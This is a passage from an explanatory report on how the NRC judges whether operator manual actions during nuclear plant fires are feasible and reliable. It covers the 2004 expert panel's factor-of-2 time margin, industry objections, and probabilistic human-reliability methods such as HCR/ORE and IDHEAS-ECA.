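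The operator also needs a usable route. Hoses may block the shortest one, and fire can damage the electrical locks on security doors. Forester and Kolaczkowski recommend allowing time for false starts, in which someone reaches a door that will not open and has to turn back. At the destination, the operator needs room to work, which may be scarce where nobody does routine jobs.

### Equipment damaged by the fire

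NUREG-1852 does not allow credit for using equipment where it could be exposed to the fire or its effects. The NRC makes exceptions only in rare cases, such as when the fire has not damaged the equipment and operators will use it well after the fire is out. The licensee must then justify why the equipment would still work, preferably in an application that considers the risk of the specific fire.

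A fire can prevent a manual action even in a room away from the fire, because a hot short in one room can jam a motor-operated valve in another. An operator could arrive early with the right tools, in a room that is cool, well lit and easy to reach, and still be unable to open the valve.

The licensee therefore has to trace each valve's cables and determine what the fire could do to the valve before the operator reaches it. If the motor could jam the valve, the analysis has to show that the handwheel will still work. If it cannot show this, the plant needs a different action or protection for the cable.

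Equipment may also depend on something else that the fire could damage. A local switch needs electrical power and a working cable to the pump it controls. Some valves need compressed air, and some pumps need cooling water. The NRC counts the equipment as available only if everything it depends on is available.

### Communications, tools and breathing apparatus

Some manual actions depend on others, so one operator may have to wait until a colleague has opened a breaker or the control room has started a pump. If the radio fails, the waiting operator either waits too long or acts too soon. The NRC asks licensees to protect the communication equipment from the fire, test it in noisy areas if possible and allow for any setup time. Staff should also practise giving short, clear messages. At Yankee-Rowe, the shift supervisor had to send the technical adviser to another part of the plant to use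 a working telephone.

Breathing apparatus makes communication harder. A mask takes time to put on, muffles speech and narrows the wearer's view, and some people find wearing one distressing. Forester and Kolaczkowski advised in 2003, as a rule of thumb, that no form of communication is reliable if people need breathing apparatus. Under the NRC's milder position in NUREG-1852, a plant may count on communication through masks if trained staff have demonstrated it. Otherwise, staff can walk to a clear area to talk, but the timeline has to include the walk.

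Operators may also need keys, ladders, flashlights, protective clothing, or special tools for turning handwheels and removing breakers. These should be kept in a fixed place that everyone knows and can reach despite the fire, and the NRC wants staff to check routinely that the portable tools are still there. The time to fetch a ladder is easy to measure, but if someone has borrowed it and not returned it, the delay could be almost any length.

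### Procedures and training

Written procedures help the crew work out what has happened and which actions to take, so nobody has to search through unfamiliar documents during a fire. They should also cover where to go, how to do the job and what tools to bring, unless every trained operator would already know this.

Even a careful crew may reach an important action too late if it comes after many other steps in the procedure. The NRC wants an early step that tells the crew to start preventive actions as soon as they confirm the fire. It also wants instructions in case the fire damages the equipment before the crew acts. For example, an operator sent to cut the power to an open valve should check that it is still open and, if it has closed, reopen it by hand.

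For reactive actions, the procedure should identify the readings that show the action is needed, including backups in case the fire affects one of them. The cue could come at any time, perhaps while the crew is working from a different page of the procedure. If time is short, the instruction may therefore need to be a "continuous action statement", which stays in force while the crew continues with other steps.

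Crews may have to follow the fire procedure and the general emergency procedures together, and the two can conflict. For example, an operator following one might cut the power to a valve that the control room later has to move under the other. Forester and Kolaczkowski recommend checking for such conflicts in advance, because an early manual action can make a later one harder or inappropriate.

Everyone who might have to perform an action needs training in it, including how to use masks and radios if the action requires them. The NRC notes that the same team will probably not be on duty for every fire, so people should practise several roles. It also says training should prepare them for events that do not follow the expected sequence. If an operator has memorised only one route and one set of readings, a locked door or a false gauge reading could delay them for longer than the task itself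 takes.

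## How much extra time is enough

An operator who reopens a valve in 12 minutes during a drill will probably take longer in a fire, when a door may be locked or the handwheel stiff. The time margin has to cover the difference. If harm follows 25 minutes after the cue, the margin is 13 minutes, or 108% of the time required. The time required usually comes from a timed demonstration, so a licensee deciding whether 13 minutes is enough has to consider how a real fire could differ from it.

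### What the margin has to cover

In NUREG-1852, the NRC calls extra time a "surrogate" for directly accounting for each source of uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty comes from conditions that a demonstration leaves out. A plant won't fill a corridor with smoke for a drill, and while the reactor is running, operators may have to describe turning a handwheel instead of turning it. They also follow one route from one starting point, although a fire elsewhere could force them to take another. Ordinary faults, such as a radio failure, may not occur during the demonstration.

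The NRC accepts a demonstration by one established crew, but the crew on duty during a fire could include someone who is physically weaker, dislikes wearing a mask or thinks less clearly under time pressure. Some crews also work together better than others. The NRC asks licensees to check, for each action, whether these differences cause major delays, though it does not assume that they do among trained staff.

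Fires also vary in how quickly they do damage. An energetic fire can disable a pump almost at once, while a slow one may damage nothing for some time. Detectors differ in sensitivity, air currents affect how a fire grows, and someone may have left combustible material in the room. These variations mostly change the time available, not the time required, so a licensee can allow for them by calculating the time available in an unfavourable fire. The margin then needs to cover only differences between people and the conditions missing from the demonstration.

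The extra time should also be enough to correct a mistake. An operator who opens the wrong breaker has to notice the error, close the breaker again and find the right one. A licensee is unlikely to include such a mistake in its demonstration.

### The search for data

In January 2004, while preparing the rule that the NRC later withdrew, NRC staff and contractors agreed to use time margins to ensure reliability. They then had to decide how large the margins should be. The best basis would have been records of how much longer operators take in real fires, but a database search found nothing they could use directly. They also rejected the data behind ANSI/ANS-58.8, an industry standard for other operator actions, as too limited and too general.

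There is some evidence that people underestimate how long an action will take. In one extreme case, staff estimated that they could align, start and control a whole train of an injection system within 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90 minutes. A 1983 NRC handbook warned that estimates are often too low and that it would not be surprising if an action took twice as long as estimated. In 2003 the NEI advised plants not to dismiss a fire scenario as unimportant if operators had less than an hour to act and expected to use more than half of it, which also implies a factor of about 2.

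None of this shows how large the margin should be. The injection case compares an estimated time with a demonstrated one, but the margin has to cover how much longer the action could take in a real fire than in a demonstration. The NRC recognised this problem and treated the evidence only as a sign that some delays are hard to foresee.

### Six experts and their method

Because it had no data, the NRC used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists. Five of the six experts it chose were its own staff: an inspection team leader, a reliability engineer who had been a senior reactor operator, an adviser on probabilistic risk, an engineering psychologist and an operations engineer with 20 years' experience as an inspector. The sixth was an independent contractor who specialised in fire and flood risk. They met at NRC headquarters in Rockville, Maryland,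 on 1–2 April and 4–5 May 2004.

The experts wanted a margin that would give high confidence of a low probability of failure. For example, the NRC suggested 95% confidence that the probability of failure was 0.01, or one failure in 100 attempts. The group decided that exact targets were impractical, so the experts estimated the margin in minutes with the general aim in mind, rather than calculating it from these numbers.

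For each scenario, a facilitator described the action and how long it had taken in an imagined demonstration. Each expert privately estimated how much time to add. The experts then compared their estimates and explained their reasoning, so that they could point out delays others had missed or object to ones that did not belong in the margin. Finally, each made a second private estimate. Time ran short at both meetings, and only the first scenario went through this process in full.

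### The first meeting: pulling fuses

The first two scenarios involved power-operated relief valves, which release steam to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. If a fire causes them to open when they should be closed, the reactor can lose a dangerous amount of cooling water. An operator can prevent this by pulling fuses to cut power to the valves.

In the first scenario, the operator pulls the fuses as a preventive action. The crew takes 5 minutes to detect and locate the fire. Giving the operator instructions, travelling to the cabinet, pulling the fuses and reporting back take a minute each, for a total of 9 minutes. The time available is 20 minutes.

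At first, one expert would have added only 1 minute and another 30. After discussion, the range narrowed to 9–18 minutes, with five of the six experts between 9 and 12. Doubling the demonstrated time gives 18 minutes, which is within the 20 available, so the NRC concluded that this action would count as reliable.

But two of the experts' revised estimates would have failed it, since adding 12 minutes gives a total of 21 and adding 18 gives 27. The agreement may also be weak evidence. One expert went from 1 minute to 10 and another from 23 to 10. They may have been persuaded by good arguments, but people also tend to move towards the middle of a group. The NRC warns in NUREG-1852 that panels can lose minority views and that a dominant member can have too much influence.

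In the second scenario, the reactive version, the crew waits until the valves have opened before sending someone to pull the fuses. Diagnosis takes 1.5 minutes and the remaining work 3 minutes, for a total of 4.5. Three experts added 7.5 minutes, and the others added 8.5, 13 and 25. The experts were in a hurry and had no chance to revise their estimates. Some also added time for delays before the valves opened, though others considered those delays irrelevant to a reactive action.

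### The second meeting: realigning a cooling system

In May the panel also discussed what a plant should account for before applying a margin, and settled much of this only during and after its work on the third scenario. The experts agreed that the calculation of the time available should assume the worst reasonable fire, and that the demonstration should be as realistic as practical. In the demonstration, operators should wear masks if they might need them, start as far away as they reasonably might be, and finish any work that would delay them in a real fire. The plant should not choose its most recently trained crew and let it rehearse.

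The third scenario is more complicated. A fire threatens the component cooling water system, which carries heat away from other plant equipment. The control room switches from Train A to Train B, and one operator opens three breakers so that the fire cannot move Train B's valves. A second operator closes a valve that connects the two trains. The first operator then goes to another room and opens the breaker for the Train A pump. The whole sequence takes 24 minutes, including 5 to detect and locate the fire.

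This time the experts estimated the delay at each step. None added any time to the 5 minutes for detection. They disagreed most about closing the connecting valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration. One expert expected it to take 14 minutes in a fire, while the others expected between 5 and 8.

The table gives the minutes each expert added in the first three scenarios. The averages are simple means of the six estimates.

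| Expert | Fuses pulled before valves open: first estimate | Fuses pulled before valves open: revised | Fuses pulled after valves open | Cooling system realigned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 13* | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 25 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Average | 12.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Demonstrated time | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 24 |

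*Expert 1 also allowed for delays in detecting the fire, so the NRC compared these 13 minutes with a base of 11.5 minutes instead of 4.5.

In the fourth scenario, the fire closes three Train B valves before the first operator can cut their power. Reopening them and restoring the flow adds 12 minutes. The panel dropped the last two steps to save time, leaving a total of 32 minutes.

The experts distinguished between delays caused by conditions missing from the demonstration and delays caused by differences between people. They discussed their estimates as they made them, and the facilitators recorded only the range for each step.

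| Step | Demonstrated time (min) | Added for missing conditions (min) | Added for differences between people (min) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detect and confirm the fire | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators reach the control room and get instructions | 3 | 1 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Operators travel to the equipment | 4 | 1–2 | 0.5–2 |
| Control room switches trains | 1 | 0.2–1 | 0–0.5 |
| Open the breakers | 3 | 0–0.5 | 1–3 |
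| Reopen three valves and restore flow | 12 | 2–6 | 2–3 |
| Close the connecting valve | 4 | 2–4 | 1–3 |
| Total | 32 | 6.2–14.5 | 5–13 |

The additions total 11.2 to 27.5 minutes. The lowest or highest figures for different steps may have come from different experts, so these totals don't necessarily match what any one expert would have added.

### How the panel reached a factor of 2

The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, a margin of at least 100%. The experts reached this figure by judgment rather than calculation. After the third scenario, many of them thought a factor of 1.5 to 2 might be reasonable, but they remembered that some of their earlier estimates had been higher. They also wanted to leave time for correcting mistakes.

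In the last two scenarios, which were the most detailed, the estimates were below a factor of 2. The NRC's summary overstates the increases in both, which makes a factor of 2 look better supported than it was. It reports that the increases in the third scenario ranged from a factor of 1.25 to about 2 and averaged about 1.5, but the experts' totals give a range of 1.17 to 1.92 and an average of 1.43. It describes the increase in the fourth as "roughly 50-100 percent", but an increase of 11.2 to 27.5 minutes is 35% to 86% of 32 minutes.

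A factor of 2 is still a defensible, cautious choice, particularly if it also has to cover mistakes. But the evidence for it consists of six people's estimates about four imagined events. The facilitators had planned to combine the estimates statistically, but later decided that the results were too limited for a strict statistical analysis. They were probably right, because a more precise average would have made the panel seem to know more than it did.

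The panel also considered setting separate margins for simple and complex actions. It decided against this because even a complex action consists mostly of routine tasks, such as opening breakers and turning valves. The complexity comes from coordinating these tasks, and the time this takes is already included in the demonstration. A multiplier therefore allows more extra time for a longer action. The panel eventually also accepted the same multiplier for preventive and reactive actions.

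The panel's factor of 2 applied only if the plant met the other criteria, performed a sound demonstration and made a reasonable calculation of the time available. A factor of 2 applied to the time taken by a rehearsed crew working without masks would not provide the protection that the panel intended.

### Why the factor became an example

A draft guide issued with the 2005 rule had suggested the factor of 2, and the industry objected. After withdrawing the rule, the NRC kept the elicitation as an appendix to NUREG-1852 to illustrate how someone might estimate a margin. The agency says it did not mean to imply "that a factor of 2 should always be shown".

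Under the final guide, a licensee can add time to the demonstrated result for each relevant uncertainty, or it can start with a deliberately long estimate of the time required and explain why that estimate already covers the uncertainties.

In its replies to comments on the draft, the NRC describes this as a trade-off. A licensee may need to add little or no time if it tests operators under conditions close to those of a real fire and assumes, when calculating the time available, that the fire immediately disables everything in the room. It needs to add more if its calculation is realistic and it tests operators under ideal conditions.

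This makes sense as long as the licensee knows roughly how much time its cautious assumptions provide. If a calculation gives 20 minutes and a more realistic one would give 35, operators have another 15 minutes to deal with delays such as a locked door. But if nobody has worked out the realistic figure, calling the 20 minutes conservative does not show that the extra time exists. The NRC acknowledges that a licensee may need further calculations when the effect of its assumptions is hard to estimate.

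### What the industry said about the draft

A group representing owners of boiling-water reactors told the NRC that it was "literally impossible" to account for every delay. The group said a licensee would have to identify every door that might be locked, estimate how long each valve might stick and consider every way a radio could fail, such as being dropped. The NRC replied that this was difficult but not impossible. It said a licensee could work out the longest likely delay of each kind, such as the time to fetch a key, and use it for most actions. The licensee would need a more detailed estimate only where using the longest delay made the total time for an action too long.

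The NRC did accept one of the owners' objections, which was about temporary conditions. It clarified that plants need to consider typical situations, such as an operator being busy with maintenance, but not rare ones that last only a few days.

The NEI repeated the industry's earlier complaint about double caution, adding that the analysis already assumed all the fire damage would happen and operators would have to perform every action. It also considered it inconsistent to let licensees use realistic values to calculate how the reactor would behave but require them to be extremely cautious about how quickly operators would act. The NRC answered that the uncertainties were real, and that a licensee could rely on caution elsewhere in its analysis if it explained how that caution covered them.

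The Tennessee Valley Authority, which operates Browns Ferry, wanted the margin to reflect a plant's other fire protection. A plant with full sprinkler coverage and professional firefighters might then need less extra time than one with a part-time brigade. The NRC replied that licensees still had to account for the uncertainties in performing the actions. That reply seems too rigid, since the NRC had argued for sprinklers in the 2005 rule partly because they can give operators more time. A licensee could presumably still count that added time when it calculates the time available.

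The NEI also criticised the panel, whose members all worked for the NRC or its contractors. The NRC pointed out that the panel included a former senior reactor operator, two experienced inspectors and a human factors specialist. That answers doubts about expertise, but not the complaint that no member worked for a company that would have to meet the margin.

The NEI predicted that analysts and reviewers would use the factor of 2 anyway, because it was the only clear number in the guide. Staffing the remote shutdown positions might realistically take 30 minutes, but a plant could have to allow an hour. The NEI also expected different inspectors to reach different judgements. The NRC said it did not expect its reviewers to fall back on the factor of 2, and that licensees would have to defend their own assumptions. It also reminded the NEI that the industry had strongly objected to a single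 "objective" margin.

The industry had asked for both predictability and flexibility, which are hard to combine. A fixed margin is predictable but will be wrong for some actions. Setting the margin for each action can avoid this problem but leaves more room for argument. In the same set of comments, the NEI asked for definitive acceptance criteria and enclosed a proposal. The NRC rejected the request, partly because it thought the proposal was inaccurate about when spurious operations occur.

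### The advisory committee's review

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent group of experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the final draft of NUREG-1852 in June 2007. Junge (2007) summarises the committee's recommendations and the agency's response in *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on the Final Draft NUREG-1852*. The committee agreed that manual actions should be feasible and reliable, and supported publication after some revisions and a further review.

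It wanted the guide to mention methods from risk assessment and human reliability analysis, which studies how and how often people make errors. The NRC added that these methods could help licensees identify the fires and actions they needed to consider, but in the published guide it neither requires nor expects licensees to use them.

The committee also asked that the guide begin by explaining how the NRC intended it to be used. The agency replied that the depth of an analysis should match the complexity of the action.

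The third recommendation was to describe the skills an expert panel needs. The NRC added a section calling for independent specialists from several disciplines, chosen to suit the fire. If radiation is a hazard, for example, the panel may need a radiation protection specialist. The NRC also warns that operators can be too optimistic about how quickly they will finish, so a panel of only operators could set the margin too low.

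Junge, an engineer on the committee's staff, considered the NRC's response satisfactory. None of the recommendations in his summary specifies how large the margin should be.

### A percentage, a number of minutes or a list of delays

The NRC had considered adding a fixed number of minutes to every demonstrated time instead of a percentage. The panel's estimates give some support to this idea. In the first three scenarios, the average addition stayed between 10 and 12 minutes, although the demonstrated time ranged from 4.5 to 24 minutes. The second scenario produced higher multiples than the first mainly because its action was shorter, and four of the six experts added fewer minutes than they had in the first.

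One reason could be that many delays have little to do with the length of the task. Putting on a mask takes as long before a 5-minute job as before a 60-minute one. But the pattern may be a coincidence, since it comes from only three scenarios. The fourth fits less well, with additions of up to 27.5 minutes, even though the experts had by then agreed to account for variation in fires when calculating the time available, rather than in the added time.

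Suppose that a licensee expects operators to lose 2 minutes putting on masks and 4 minutes going around a blocked corridor, and that a slower crew would take 20% longer than the one in the demonstration. These numbers are invented. The table gives the total time that a plant would need to have available under each of the three methods.

| Method | 5-minute action | 60-minute action |
|---|---:|---:|
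| Double the demonstrated time | 10 min | 120 min |
| Add 10 minutes | 15 min | 70 min |
| Add the listed delays | 12 min | 78 min |

If the list is accurate, doubling the time gives operators 2 minutes too few for the short action. Doubling would also rule out the long action at a plant with 90 minutes available, even though operators would finish with 12 minutes to spare. Adding 10 minutes is enough for the short action but 8 minutes too few for the long one.

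A real 60-minute action would probably involve more people and several rooms, each with a door that might be locked. The list of delays should then be longer, and doubling the time might no longer be excessive. The panel's experience is of little help here because its longest scenario took 32 minutes.

Listing the delays fits the extra time to the action best, but it allows no time for delays the analyst forgets. A percentage or a fixed number of minutes gives some protection against unforeseen delays, and a reviewer can check it in seconds. A licensee could combine the methods by adding a fixed allowance for delays such as masks and detours, a percentage for slower work and some further time for the unexpected. The NRC's guide allows this, but the licensee would have to justify each number, and in 2004 the NRC could find no data that would help with that.

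## From a time margin to a failure probability

An operator who reopens a valve in 12 minutes, with 24 minutes available, meets the factor of 2 that the NRC's expert panel chose in 2004. Meeting that factor does not show how many crews in a hundred would be late, because that depends on how much crews differ in speed, which a licensee can't learn by timing one crew.

### Turning minutes into a probability

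One way to estimate the number is to assume that the time required varies between crews along a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail on the slow side. That suits manual actions, because a crew that usually needs 12 minutes might take 12 minutes longer in a fire but can't take 12 minutes less. The probability of being late is then:

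P(too late) = 1 − Φ[ln(A / m) / σ]

- A is the time available, which is a fixed number here.
- m is the median time required, so half of all crews are faster than m and half are slower.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- σ (sigma) is the spread, or more exactly the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times. If the median is 12 minutes, about two-thirds of crews take between 9 and 16 minutes when σ is 0.3, and between 7 and 20 when it is 0.5.
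- Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share of crews that are too slow.

For the valve, A / m is 2, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. Dividing by a σ of 0.3 gives 2.31, and 99.0% of a bell curve lies below 2.31 standard deviations. The probability of being late is therefore about 0.010, or one crew in a hundred. If σ is 0.5, the same margin gives a probability of 0.083, or one crew in twelve.

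Both values of σ are assumptions for the sake of illustration, and the arithmetic is not the NRC's.

### What a single demonstration leaves uncertain

The licensee has timed only one crew, so it doesn't know the median time. That crew may have been faster than most, and the crew on duty during the fire may be slower than most. When the two times vary independently, their variances add, so σ has to be multiplied by √2. With a σ of 0.3, this raises the probability of being late from 0.010 to about 0.05. Timing four crews and using the geometric mean of their times would lower it to about 0.02.

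A fire that slows everyone down has a larger effect. If every step takes 50% longer, the median rises from 12 minutes to 18, and the failure probability is about 0.17 even if the licensee knew the original median exactly.

The table gives the probability of being late when the time available is twice the assumed median.

| Situation | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The licensee knows the median | 0.010 | 0.083 |
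| The licensee has timed only one crew | 0.051 | 0.16 |
| The licensee knows the median, but the fire makes everything take 50% longer | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| The licensee has timed only one crew, and the fire makes everything take 50% longer | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The NRC had suggested to its panel a goal of 95% confidence that the probability of failure was 0.01. If the licensee knew the median time, a factor of 2 would just reach 0.01 at a σ of 0.3, but at a σ of 0.5 it would need a factor of 3.2. If it had timed only one crew, it would need a factor of about 3.3 at a σ of 0.3, and 7.3 at 0.5, to have 95% confidence. The panel was probably right to call exact targets impractical.

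These figures rest on several assumptions. The crew in the demonstration has to be typical, although a licensee might prefer to use its best crew. The licensee has to know σ, which it cannot estimate from one run. The fire has to slow all crews equally, without increasing the differences between them. The shape of the distribution also matters, because the failure probability depends on the slowest few crews. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal one would give 0.0015 instead of 0.010.

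The calculation can also be too pessimistic if, as the industry complained, engineers already underestimate the time available. Suppose a cautious estimate gives 24 minutes and a realistic one would give 42. Even at a σ of 0.5, using the realistic estimate lowers the probability of being late from 0.083 to 0.006. The industry's argument is therefore strong wherever a licensee can show that the extra 18 minutes exist.

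### How fire risk analysts use time

Analysts who estimate the risk of a plant fire need a failure probability for each action the plant relies on, and a licensee that adopts NFPA 805 must supply these estimates. Their main guidance is NUREG-1921, which the NRC wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation. The analyst first checks whether the action is feasible. If it is not, the analyst assumes that it fails, and otherwise estimates its failure probability.

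The feasibility check in the *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* resembles the one in NUREG-1852. Its criteria, as given in a 2020 supplement on leaving the control room, include time, staffing, cues, procedures and training, access, tools and working equipment. But in a risk analysis, an action that meets all the criteria still has some probability of failing, which the analyst has to estimate.

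One method for doing so is HCR/ORE, which stands for human cognitive reliability and operator reliability experiments. Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, gives its formula for the probability that a crew does not respond in time:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ], where T = Tsw − tm

Tsw is the whole time window, and tm is the manipulation time, which is how long operators need to carry out the action once they know what to do. T½ is the crew's median response time, and σ is again the spread of the logarithms. The formula has the same form as the earlier one but covers only noticing and diagnosing the problem, so the analyst subtracts the manipulation time from the window and compares the remainder with the median response time. If the window starts before the cue arrives, the analyst must also subtract the wait for the cue.

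Suppose the valve's 12 minutes consist of 4 minutes for diagnosis and 8 for travelling and turning the handwheel. That leaves 16 of the 24 available minutes for diagnosis, which is four times the median. With a σ of 0.5, the probability of responding too late is about 0.003. If diagnosis took 8 minutes and the manual work 4, it would be about 0.03. The time margin is 12 minutes in both cases, but the longer diagnosis is riskier because the formula treats the diagnosis time as variable and the time for manual work as fixed.

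The formula treats the manipulation time as fixed, which is a doubtful simplification for an action outside the control room. The operator may have to go around a blocked corridor or struggle with a stiff handwheel. If the manual work in the first case took 12 minutes instead of 8, the failure probability would rise from 0.003 to 0.014. An analyst who uses HCR/ORE for a manual action should probably start with a manipulation time that already includes such delays.

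### The time term in the NRC's newer method

The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, a method for estimating human error when assessing events and conditions at plants. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes the two components of the estimate. Pt is the probability that the crew runs out of time, and Pc is the probability that it makes a cognitive error, such as misunderstanding what has happened. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, explain that the total error probability is the sum of the two, and warn that single values for the time required and the time available can hide the risk from slow crews and difficult conditions.

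To calculate Pt, an analyst gives a distribution to both the time available and the time the crew needs. For each possible value of the time available, the analyst finds the chance that the crew needs longer, then averages these chances, weighted by how likely each value is. If both distributions are lognormal and independent, and both have a spread of 0.3, a factor of 2 between their medians gives a Pt of about 0.05. A licensee that has timed only one crew gets the same result, because that case also combines two equal spreads.

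Analysts rarely have a distribution for the time available. They usually calculate it from when a reading, such as a water level, will cross a limit, and operators can change that moment by adjusting a flow. Until better guidance exists, Chang recommends using a fixed value for the time available in conventional risk analyses. An NRC example for a confined space compares a normal distribution of the time required with a fixed limit of 60 seconds.

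More is known about the time required, at least inside control rooms. Chang reports that lognormal distributions generally fit crews' response times in simulators better than the alternatives. Analysts often describe the spread of these times by an "error factor", the 95th percentile divided by the median. The error factor could reach 6 in the data Chang cites, and he considers 2 a reasonable bound for actions that take a long time. These values correspond to a σ of about 1.09 and 0.42, respectively. If the time available is twice the median, about 26% of crews would be late at an error factor of 6, and 5% at an error factor of 2.

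A preliminary analysis also found that times varied most for actions that took less than about 20 minutes. That fits the estimates of the 2004 panel, whose members added proportionally more time to short actions. A fixed percentage margin may therefore protect long actions better than short ones.

There are two reasons not to apply these error factors directly to operating a valve in a distant room. IDHEAS defines the time required as the time a crew needs if it makes no cognitive errors, but the simulator data include crews that started with the wrong procedure and later corrected themselves. An analyst who uses the full spread for Pt and then adds Pc may therefore count some of the same errors twice. Chang also says that few data exist on how long tasks take outside the control room, where operators perform manual actions. The true spread there could be larger or smaller.

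Later work has also concentrated on the control room. Yang et al. studied individual operators on a simulator and excluded work in the field and communication between operators. In January 2025, an NRC memo announced a report in which a group of the agency's analysts recommended improvements to IDHEAS-ECA and its guidance.

### What the experts said about time

The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the basis for Pt, partly through an expert elicitation. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes the process. On 20 July 2022, four NRC specialists in human reliability and two industry consultants met online for two and a half hours. Each expert had about four or five minutes to answer each of three requests for information without interruption, and could change an answer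 after hearing the others.

Two former members of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent comments by email, because they were hard to schedule and PNNL worried that their prominence might lead the others to defer to them.

PNNL asked this panel how analysts work out the time required and the time available, and what makes these values uncertain. Unlike the 2004 panel, it did not estimate any times, so the workshop could not supply a σ. Its most useful idea came from an industry expert, who divided actions into three cases. If the time required clearly exceeds the time available, the action will fail. If the time required is clearly much shorter, the chance of running out of time is negligible. Only actions between these extremes need probability distributions.

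This is sensible, and similar to the NRC's view that a short justification is enough for a simple task with hours to spare. But an analyst needs some idea of the spread to decide what "clearly" means. With a factor of 3, about one crew in 8,000 would be late if σ is 0.3, but about one in six would be late if the error factor is 6.

The experts also thought the method's guidance understated the uncertainty in the time available, and they suggested a new study of how to estimate it. The guidance cited the inputs to the computer codes that calculate temperatures, pressures and flows as a source of uncertainty. But one of the two former committee members thought most of the uncertainty came from how analysts use the results of a few runs. For example, an analyst might apply one calculated time to a range of fires that would damage the plant differently.

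Another emailed comment recommended asking experts for the shortest and longest times first, because experts who start from a single value tend to treat it as the average. The 2004 panel's facilitator instead gave its members a demonstrated time and asked how much to add, so their estimates may have stayed too close to that time.

### A Korean estimate for one manual action

At a conference in October 2024, Choi, Kang and Jung of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute presented a worked estimate for a manual action in *Case Study about Operator Manual Action Quantification for Fire PSA*. They considered a fire that causes an unwanted start of the containment spray pumps, which drain a tank of water that the plant may need later. If the control room cannot stop the pumps, someone has to go to the switchgear room and open their breakers.

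A thermal-hydraulic calculation gave a window of 60 minutes. The cue arrived after 15 minutes, and the researchers assumed that operators would take 3 minutes to recognise it if the fire was outside the control room, or 5 minutes if it was inside. They based the time needed to open the breakers on operators' opinions.

| | Fire outside the control room | Fire inside the control room |
|---|---:|---:|
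| Time left after operators recognise the cue | 42 min | 40 min |
| Time to open the breakers | 20 min | 20 min |
| Time to put on breathing apparatus | – | 5 min |
| Time left for diagnosis | 22 min | 15 min |
| Probability of a diagnosis error | 0.021 | 0.189 |
| Probability of an execution error | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Total probability of failure | 0.025 | 0.199 |

The action is about eight times as likely to fail if the fire is in the control room, mainly because of how the researchers adjusted for the quality of the alarms, procedures and training, not because there is less time for diagnosis. Before these adjustments, the probability of a diagnosis error was lower for the control room fire, at 0.038 compared with 0.064, partly because the researchers assumed that the shift technical adviser would be absent in the other case. They then multiplied the probability by 5 for the control room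 fire and by 0.33 for the other one. Crews rarely practise a fire and another emergency together, for example, and during a control room fire they would have to use two sets of procedures.

Operators have 45 minutes from the cue to complete the action. For the fire outside the control room, recognising the cue and opening the breakers take 23 minutes, so the margin is slightly below a factor of 2 even without time for diagnosis. A reviewer who requires a factor of 2 would reject both versions of the action, although one is far more likely to succeed than the other.

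Choi and colleagues argue that it is hard to prove under NUREG-1852 that an action has enough extra time, and suggest that a calculated probability could be another way to show that the action is reliable. The calculation makes the reasons for failure easier to see, but the 0.025 is not a measured failure rate, because it depends on operators' estimates of their own speed, which may be optimistic, and on multipliers the researchers chose by rating the conditions. If opening the breakers took 30 minutes instead of 20, only 12 minutes would remain for diagnosis.

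### Errors that extra time may not correct

In the Korean estimate, diagnosis errors account for 84% of the probability of failure for the fire outside the control room and 95% for the fire inside it. A timed demonstration reveals little about these errors, because the participants know which action the licensee wants to time. An operator who closes the wrong valve in 8 minutes would be well within the time limit, but the plant would be no safer. Similarly, a person with plenty of time to review a machine's recommendation may still miss an error in it.

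Some crews never start the action because they don't notice the problem. Chang describes a training scenario in which 14 crews had to notice that a cooling water pump had stopped. The alarm panel was dark beforehand, so there were no other alarms to distract them, and nothing else made the change hard to detect. One crew still missed it. The comments on its performance include "Key alarm not seen due to poor practices" and a "lack of questioning attitude". One failure among 14 crews is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that a trained crew can miss an alarm in good conditions.

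Chang thinks detecting a problem through general awareness may be much less reliable than looking for it as part of a procedure. The difference could be important for reactive actions, because during a fire an operator may have to notice that one valve's indicator light has changed. Adding a step to the fire procedure to check the valve might then reduce the risk more than another ten minutes would.

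Suppose that 3% of crews misdiagnose a problem and never realise it, and that σ is 0.3. If the time available is twice the median, another 1% of crews finish too late, so 4% fail in total. Allowing three times the median almost eliminates lateness, but the 3% still fail, so extra time can prevent at most a quarter of the failures.

However, the two kinds of failure are not always clearly separate. Given enough time, a crew may see that the water level is still falling and reconsider its diagnosis. For this reason, the 2004 panel wanted the margin to allow for mistakes that the crew corrects. Chang says that IDHEAS-ECA's guidance does not yet make clear whether its probabilities already include such recoveries, so an analyst could count the benefit of a long time window twice or leave it out.

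Estimating Pc is difficult in other ways too. The NRC method considers failures in detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action and coordination between teams. NRC analysts who tried it were unsure when they could leave out failures of understanding and decision-making. They also could not confidently choose between the ten levels that some of the performance factors have. A probability given to two decimal places can therefore depend on which analyst estimated it.

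### Deciding to leave the control room

These problems are worst when a fire forces the crew to abandon the control room. NUREG-1852 does not count the steps involved in abandonment as manual actions, but someone must first decide to leave, and the crew must then operate equipment by hand in much the same way.

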